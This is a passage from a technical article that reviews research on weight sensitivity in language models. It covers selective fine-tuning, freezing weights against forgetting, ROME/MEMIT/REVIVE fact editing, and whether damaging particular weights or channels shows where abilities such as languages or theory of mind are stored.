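so the largest ones lie where a few large row factors meet a few large column factors. Liu and colleagues usually kept between 32 and 128 components, which makes the pattern less strict.

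Choosing the largest weights to train works poorly both in this study and in *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and colleagues trained equal numbers of small, large or random weights in BERT, and accuracy was highest with the smallest weights and lowest with the largest. The smallest weights also did better than the weights with the largest gradients, which trained well at a learning rate of 0.0003 but diverged at 0.001, the rate that suited the small weights.

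Zhou et al. and Guo et al. thus disagree about whether it is better to train small weights or weights with large gradients. Their training methods differ, and forward-only training gains more from picking weights with large gradients. Engineers choosing which weights to train should therefore test each selection with the training algorithm they plan to use, and tune the learning rate for each one.

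### Freezing the sensitive weights

Zhang and colleagues at Fudan tried the opposite approach, freezing the core linguistic region so that new training would not disturb it. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 Arabic sentences, either changing all the weights or keeping the top-scoring 5% fixed. The table gives perplexity after training at the higher of two learning rates.

| Language tested | All weights trained | Top 5% frozen |
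|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.566 | 3.557 |
| English | 20.557 | 18.796 |
| Chinese | 563.423 | 90.84 |

The model learned Arabic equally well with or without freezing, but freezing greatly reduced the rise in its Chinese perplexity. It still ended up higher than the original model's, which was below 9 in the team's other tests. Freezing prevented only about two-fifths of the increase in average loss.

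Freezing the sensitive weights made little difference at a learning rate ten times lower. This fits the step-size explanation, since small steps disturb these weights less. Zhang and colleagues consider freezing unsuitable for very large datasets and suggest limiting how far the sensitive weights can move instead.

The experiment compared freezing this region only with training every weight. Freezing a random 5% of the weights, or the largest 5%, would show how much of the benefit depends on the choice of region.

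Training only small weights can also limit forgetting. Zhou and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet101, on one set of pictures and then another. With their method, final accuracy on the first set was 83.77%, compared with 29.59% after ordinary training with AdamW. Both results suggest that the influential weights should change very little or not at all when the goal is to add an ability without losing old ones.

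### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, without retraining the model. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by changing one down matrix.

ROME first records the matrix's input k when the model reads the landmark's name. It then searches for an output v that would make the model name the new city. The edit has to turn k into v while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. If A is the average of $xx^\top$ over ordinary text, as in K-FAC, the solution is

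$$\Delta W = \frac{(v-Wk)\,(A^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top A^{-1}k}.$$

The edit is an outer product, so it has rank one. Multiplying it by k gives exactly v − Wk, the required correction to the output.

Suppose k is (1, 2, 0), the correction is (3, −1), and A is the identity matrix. The edit is then:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

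The edit changes two columns, but it doesn't affect every input that uses them. The input (2, −1, 0) uses both and still gives its old output, because the changes in the first row cancel (0.6 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0), as do those in the second. ROME therefore targets a direction, here (1, 2, 0), rather than a row or column.

The inverse of A also makes the edit smaller along directions where inputs are usually large. If A is diagonal, the change in column j is proportional to $k_j/A_{jj}$, so a column that normally receives large inputs changes less. A good edit therefore tends to avoid the columns that look most sensitive on a map of squared gradients. The best direction depends on the input that represents the fact, which the map doesn't show.

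### What happens after thousands of edits?

Many edits can ruin a model, even though one edit may do little harm. Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. The model worked well at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

The matrices' dominant singular directions, which are very sensitive to added errors, gradually turned until some were nearly at right angles to where they had started. The space formed by these directions changed most sharply after about round 15, when performance was already falling. This timing doesn't prove that either change caused the other.

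The proposed remedy, REVIVE, filters each edit before applying it. It writes the edit in terms of the original matrix's singular directions,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much the edit sends input direction $v_j$ to output direction $u_i$. It then finds the top k directions, whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total, and sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero if either i or j is among them. What remains of the edit changes only the weaker directions.

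The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores after 10,000 edits on each of two sets of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE.

| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, new fact | 7.0% | 62.3% | 95.6% |
| CounterFact, new fact reworded | 9.4% | 55.0% | 84.6% |
| CounterFact, related facts preserved | 89.7% | 48.1% | 62.2% |
| ZsRE, new fact | 35.7% | 0.08% | 83.5% |

CounterFact only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, so even a broken model can score about 50%. The ZsRE result shows the collapse more clearly.

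Models edited with REVIVE also kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tests. With MEMIT alone, performance fell close to zero after 3,000 edits, and with AlphaEdit, a method designed for repeated edits, it collapsed after 8,000. But REVIVE's edits still affected related facts, and the score for preserving them fell from 89.7% to 62.2%.

The filter may help partly by keeping the matrix from growing. In GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, Zhang and colleagues measured the size of one edited matrix in two ways:

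| | Before editing | MEMIT, 10,000 edits | With REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 688,000 | 3,920,000 | 830,000 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 105.5 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

With MEMIT alone, the first measure grew less than sixfold and the second almost 200-fold. If every weight had grown by the same factor, both measures would have grown by that factor too, so most of the increase must be in relatively few weights. The matrix has 67 million weights, but one with about 35,000 equal weights and zeros elsewhere would have the same two measures. The growth could be concentrated in a few rows and columns, since edits are sums of outer products, but these measures don't show where it is.

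REVIVE almost eliminated this growth, so its success doesn't show how much the protected directions matter in themselves. PRUNE and RECT, two methods that restrict edits in other ways, did much worse than MEMIT with REVIVE, which suggests not every restriction works. A closer test would remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, or shrink the unfiltered edits until the matrix grew no more than it does with REVIVE. Until then, the safest choice for repeated edits is to avoid the dominant directions and monitor the size of the matrix.

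## Do sensitive rows and columns show where abilities are stored?

ROME can change which city a model names for a landmark by altering one down matrix, so at least some answers depend on particular weights. Researchers often make the stronger claim that certain weights store an ability if damaging them destroys it. Zhang and colleagues reasoned this way about the core linguistic region.

The weights in sensitive rows and columns may carry a signal that every ability needs, rather than store particular abilities. Massive activations are an example of such a signal, since the model's performance collapses without them even though they contain no information about any particular text.

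### How to tell the two apart

If a set of weights stores one ability, damaging those weights should harm that ability and leave others mostly intact. That result alone is weak evidence that the ability is stored there. Suppose removing one set of weights cuts a model's arithmetic score from 60% to 20% and leaves its spelling score at 95%. Arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt than spelling. But if removing a second set ruins spelling and spares arithmetic, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

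Even when damage to a part removes only one ability, that doesn't prove the part stored the ability. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start several video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect, but some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors did simple, general jobs, such as adding binary digits, that only one of the games happened to need.

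### Weights for theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In one common test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to predict that she thinks it contains chocolate.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for the weights behind this ability. In each matrix, they selected the weights with the largest squared gradients on such stories and excluded any that were also among the most sensitive on web text. They then set the weights still selected to the average of the matrix's other weights, which is normally close to zero. They tried 25 selection sizes, none above 0.005% of a matrix, and reported whichever did the most damage.

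Changing as little as about 0.001% of the weights clearly lowered the scores. The average score fell from 57.2% to 45.6% across 14 models with rotary encoding, which marks word order by rotating query and key coordinates. Changing randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

The test also includes control stories in which Sam's belief is true, for example because the label is correct or she looks inside. A model can answer these just by stating the facts. If the selected weights stored the ability to represent false beliefs, the false-belief scores should fall much more than the control scores. The table separates the published false-belief and control scores.

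| Model | False belief | True belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% → 26.0% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 53.0% | 61.7% → 50.3% | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 73.3% → 50.8% | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Average of 14 rotary models | 40.9% → 32.2% | 62.7% → 50.0% | – |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (no rotary encoding) | 67.3% → 67.8% | 60.0% → 62.0% | 7.77 → 7.67 |

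Llama-3-8B shows the expected pattern, but most of the models don't. On average, the false-belief and control scores both fell by about a fifth, and the control scores fell by more points in nine of the 14 models. The damage therefore seems to affect the ability to follow a short story more than the ability to reason about false beliefs.

Most of the models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and their MMLU scores usually fell. Scores fell most on logical fallacies and moral scenarios, but changed little or improved on global facts and high-school mathematics. This is some evidence of selectivity, but Wu and colleagues did not look for weights with the opposite effect.

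Excluding the weights that matter on web text doesn't remove every generally important weight. If only the top 0.003% are excluded, a weight that ranks just below that cutoff on web text can stay in the selection.

### The link to word order

The selected weights share rows and columns. Wu and colleagues divided the rank of each selection pattern by the number of rows or columns it touched. Scattered weights would give a ratio close to 1, but in Llama-3-8B it averaged 0.58 for the query matrices and 0.30 for the up matrices.

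In the query and key matrices, the weights also clustered at particular rotation speeds, usually those at which the queries and keys had their largest values. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, for example, both the weights and the large values clustered around pairs 39 and 40 of the 64 pairs of coordinates in a head.

The way attention works would produce this match on almost any task. A head's score for two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, so the derivative of the score with respect to a query coordinate is the key's value at that coordinate. Rows of the query matrix therefore have large gradients at coordinates where the keys are large. Large queries have the same effect on the rows of the key matrix.

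Changing these weights disturbed attention to the first token, which normally receives much of it. In the example studied, at positions where this attention shifted noticeably, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. Both vectors also became slightly shorter, and together these changes reduced their dot product by about a fifth. Many heads rely on the first token whatever the text is about, so this result is better explained by disruption of a shared signal than by loss of stored social knowledge.

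No selection size lowered the score of Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models support theory of mind in a different way. But Jamba is the only model of this kind they tested, and it also replaces most of its attention layers with a recurrent mechanism. Training two models that differ only in whether they use rotary encoding would show whether the encoding explains the result.

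### Regions for single languages

The evidence for selective damage is much stronger for languages. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on six languages, one at a time, and for each language took the 1% of weights with the highest first-order scores. They then removed from each set every weight that was also in the top or bottom 1% for another language. This should exclude most of the core region, whose loss ruins the model's ability in all languages.

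The table shows perplexity after they deleted what was left of each set.

| Region deleted | Arabic | Russian | Spanish | Korean | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 12.1 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Arabic | **135.0** | 13.8 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Russian | 7.1 | **41.4** | 17.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 13.3 | **64.5** | 5.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Korean | 7.3 | 12.8 | 17.9 | **13.1** | 6.2 | 9.2 |
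| Vietnamese | 7.3 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 5.3 | **27.8** | 9.4 |
| Chinese | 7.7 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | **12.1** |

Each deletion mainly harmed the language it targeted, and no other score rose by more than 15%. General fragility can't explain this, because every language was badly affected by only one deletion. The effect was weakest for Chinese.

Deleting one language's region also raised perplexity in some similar languages. Deleting the Russian region raised it in Ukrainian, a close relative, from 9.4 to 22.6, but by less than 10% in each of the other nine languages in the comparison. Deleting the Arabic region raised it in Persian from 6.5 to 43.4. Persian is not related to Arabic but uses almost the same alphabet, so part of that region probably handles letters rather than grammar. Deleting the Korean region raised perplexity in Japanese by 38%. Those two languages have different scripts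 but similar sentence structure, so shared letters can't be the whole explanation.

The Arabic and Vietnamese regions clustered in different rows of the query matrix. Because these rows correspond to coordinates of attention heads, this suggests that the two languages depend partly on different heads.

The model apparently loses the ability to use the language but keeps its knowledge of facts. Without the Arabic region, it could no longer complete an Arabic sentence about the number of months in a year, but it still completed the same sentence in English and Chinese.

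The apparently larger loss on an Arabic version of MMLU is hard to interpret because the damaged model had begun to answer A to most questions. Its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was not A fell from 25.6% to 1.5%, but this drop doesn't measure how much knowledge the model retained.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports a similar division in a test that used models to predict people's brain responses to language. Removing about 1% of core weights sharply worsened the predictions in nearly all models. Removing the weights specific to English, French or Chinese worsened them mainly for speakers of that language.

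### Do other abilities have their own channels?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested whether some feed-forward channels serve only one language or subject. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. For each category of text, they selected the 2% of channels whose activity was most specific to it, excluding the channels that were most active overall. They then silenced these channels and measured how much more damage this did than silencing an equal number of random ones.

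Silencing the channels for English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code harmed almost only the model's performance in that language. In Mistral-7B, silencing the Chinese channels raised the average loss per token by 8.58 in Chinese but by only 0.013 in English. The increase in Chinese multiplies perplexity by about 5,000.

By contrast, silencing the channels for an academic subject such as biology or history did little damage specific to that subject, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. A model's activations can therefore contain information about a subject without that information depending on a separate set of channels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that languages get their own channels because their training texts share few tokens, whereas texts on different subjects use much the same words.

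Their results also show that the label "code channels" can be misleading. Silencing these channels cut accuracy on math problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random channels did. With tests on only code and ordinary prose, the channels would have seemed specific to code, just as some transistors seemed specific to Donkey Kong.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found finer divisions by selecting channels differently. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each channel by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by the slope of the model's preference for one answer over the other.

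This automatically removes many shared signals. A constant signal has the same value in both versions, so it scores zero even if the model would fail without it.

The table shows how much accuracy fell on average when Han and colleagues disrupted the top 0.1% of channels for one task and tested the model on another.

| Channels disrupted | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
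|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

All four domains pass the two-way test, although the effect is smallest for social reasoning, which includes theory of mind. The disruption replaced each channel's value with the one it would have had for the other version of the problem. Setting the channels to zero or to their averages instead had similar effects, so the selectivity doesn't depend on that choice of value.

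### Task differences in the mutagenesis screen

When Hu and colleagues changed Llama-2-7B and Zephyr block by block, they also found damage that depended on the task. Changes to several columns in the down matrix of Zephyr's layer 30 badly disrupted all three written descriptions, but no change in that matrix altered any of the 21 multiple-choice answers. Some changes elsewhere lowered the multiple-choice score without affecting the description of the fruit fly.

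The two tests differ in more than the ability they require, so this pattern doesn't establish a double dissociation. A small disturbance changes a long, randomly sampled description more easily than a single-letter answer, and Zephyr's multiple-choice answers were very stable. In more than a third of its matrices, including two-thirds of those after layer 16, no change affected these answers. The lack of effects in the layer 30 matrix is therefore typical of Zephyr's later layers and doesn't show that the matrix specializes in descriptions.

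In addition, a column of a down matrix affects the output only when its channel is active. If a block's 64 channels produce large values during descriptions and near-zero values during multiple-choice questions, enlarging their weights will disturb only the descriptions. Measuring the channels' values on both kinds of prompt would test this.

One result from the screen contradicts the idea that sensitive rows and columns show where abilities are stored. In layer 28, changes in two rows of the gate matrix made Zephyr write something other than A, B, C or D. About a third of these changes left no valid answers. The rest left some, and all of those matched the intact model's answers, including the wrong ones. The model apparently kept its knowledge but lost the ability to answer in the required form.

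### Why did some changes produce poems?

A few changes made Zephyr describe the fruit fly's life cycle in a poem or a dialogue. Hu and colleagues tried these altered models on 151 prompts and found that each tended to start its answers with its own unusual word. One model began 101 answers with "staring", while the intact model most often began with "The", which it did in 76 answers.

Changes that produced the same unusual first word mostly shared one or a few row positions, even in different layers, while their column positions looked random. The changes that produced "staring", for example, were in the down matrices of layers 1, 14 and 30. Changes that produced different words often shared columns. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the rows were shared.

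The residual stream offers a simple explanation. A row of a down matrix writes to the same dimension in every layer. Setting a block with rows R and columns C to the value v therefore adds about the same amount to 64 dimensions of the stream. If later layers leave this addition mostly intact, the score of each vocabulary token t changes by about

$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{v}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\left(\sum_{j\in C}u_j\right)\left(\sum_{i\in R}\gamma_i E_{ti}\right),$$

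where $u_j$ is the value of channel j, $\gamma_i$ is the final normalization weight and E is the matrix that turns the stream into token scores.

Only the last factor differs between tokens, and it depends on the rows alone. The columns determine the size and sign of the change. Blocks in the same rows should therefore favour the same word in any layer, provided the sign is the same. Columns with very active channels should produce strong effects in many rows, which would explain why different words share columns. The approximation should work best in layer 30, because only one layer follows it, and less well in layer 1.

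The first word could then explain the rest of the output. A text about fruit flies that opens with "staring" is more likely to continue as a poem than one that opens with "The". This would also explain why the altered models still did about as well as the original on coding tasks and the full MMLU test. On this account, the changed weights make one word more likely and contain nothing about poetry. It would be simple to test this by calculating which tokens the 64 dimensions favour and by giving the intact model "staring" as its first word.

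### Comparing damaged models with aphasic patients

Brain researchers have long studied where abilities reside through the effects of brain damage, often in people with aphasia, a loss of language that commonly follows a stroke. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares how 88 patients and the model LLaVA-13B named the same 175 pictures.

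The researchers damaged one layer at a time by multiplying the weights of randomly chosen units by random factors. They repeated this at many strengths, producing about 37 million naming attempts, and sorted the answers into eight categories, including correct answers. They checked whether patients and the model gave each kind of answer to the same pictures.

It did for six of the eight categories, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The exceptions were real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unlike the target. Yang and colleagues had predicted these exceptions because the model handles text and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. They take the result as evidence that human speech has separate stages for choosing a word and for assembling its sounds.

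However, the correlations measure which pictures are difficult for the patients and the model, not what kinds of errors they make. For 117 of the pictures, both most often failed by giving no answer. On the rest, their most common errors never matched. When the team ran the same model through a second version of their software, the agreement fell from six categories to only one or two.

The damage in the study was random, so the results provide little evidence about whether particular rows or columns store abilities. But they show that general damage can produce an orderly pattern, with errors appearing on harder pictures first. Researchers who don't compare their results with random damage could mistake such a pattern for the loss of a specific ability.

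How researchers label the errors matters too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a classifier to sort the output of damaged models into types of aphasia, and reports that the effects of removing components depend on the classifier's training data.

### What can researchers infer from a sensitivity map?

A map for one task shows where changes to the weights would affect that task, but not whether they would affect other tasks less, because large inputs and gradients create stripes whatever the text is about. The core linguistic region and most of the theory-of-mind results are consistent with these changes harming the model's performance in general.

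Comparing maps for different tasks is more useful. Damage was most selective in studies that first excluded weights or channels important to every task, or that scored only the difference between two versions of a problem. Differences between maps still need to be tested. For example, the top feed-forward channels for code and for Wikipedia articles mostly differ, but researchers would have to damage each set and test the model on both kinds of text to learn whether the two abilities can be separated.

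If damaging one set of weights impairs only the first ability and damaging another set impairs only the second, researchers can conclude that the model relies on different weights for the two abilities. To claim that the weights store an ability or a fact, they also need to check whether the model can still show it in another way. Damaging weights that store a fact should leave the model unable to give that fact in any language or in answer to any form of question. Neither damaging the Arabic region nor damaging the two gate rows in Zephyr had this effect.
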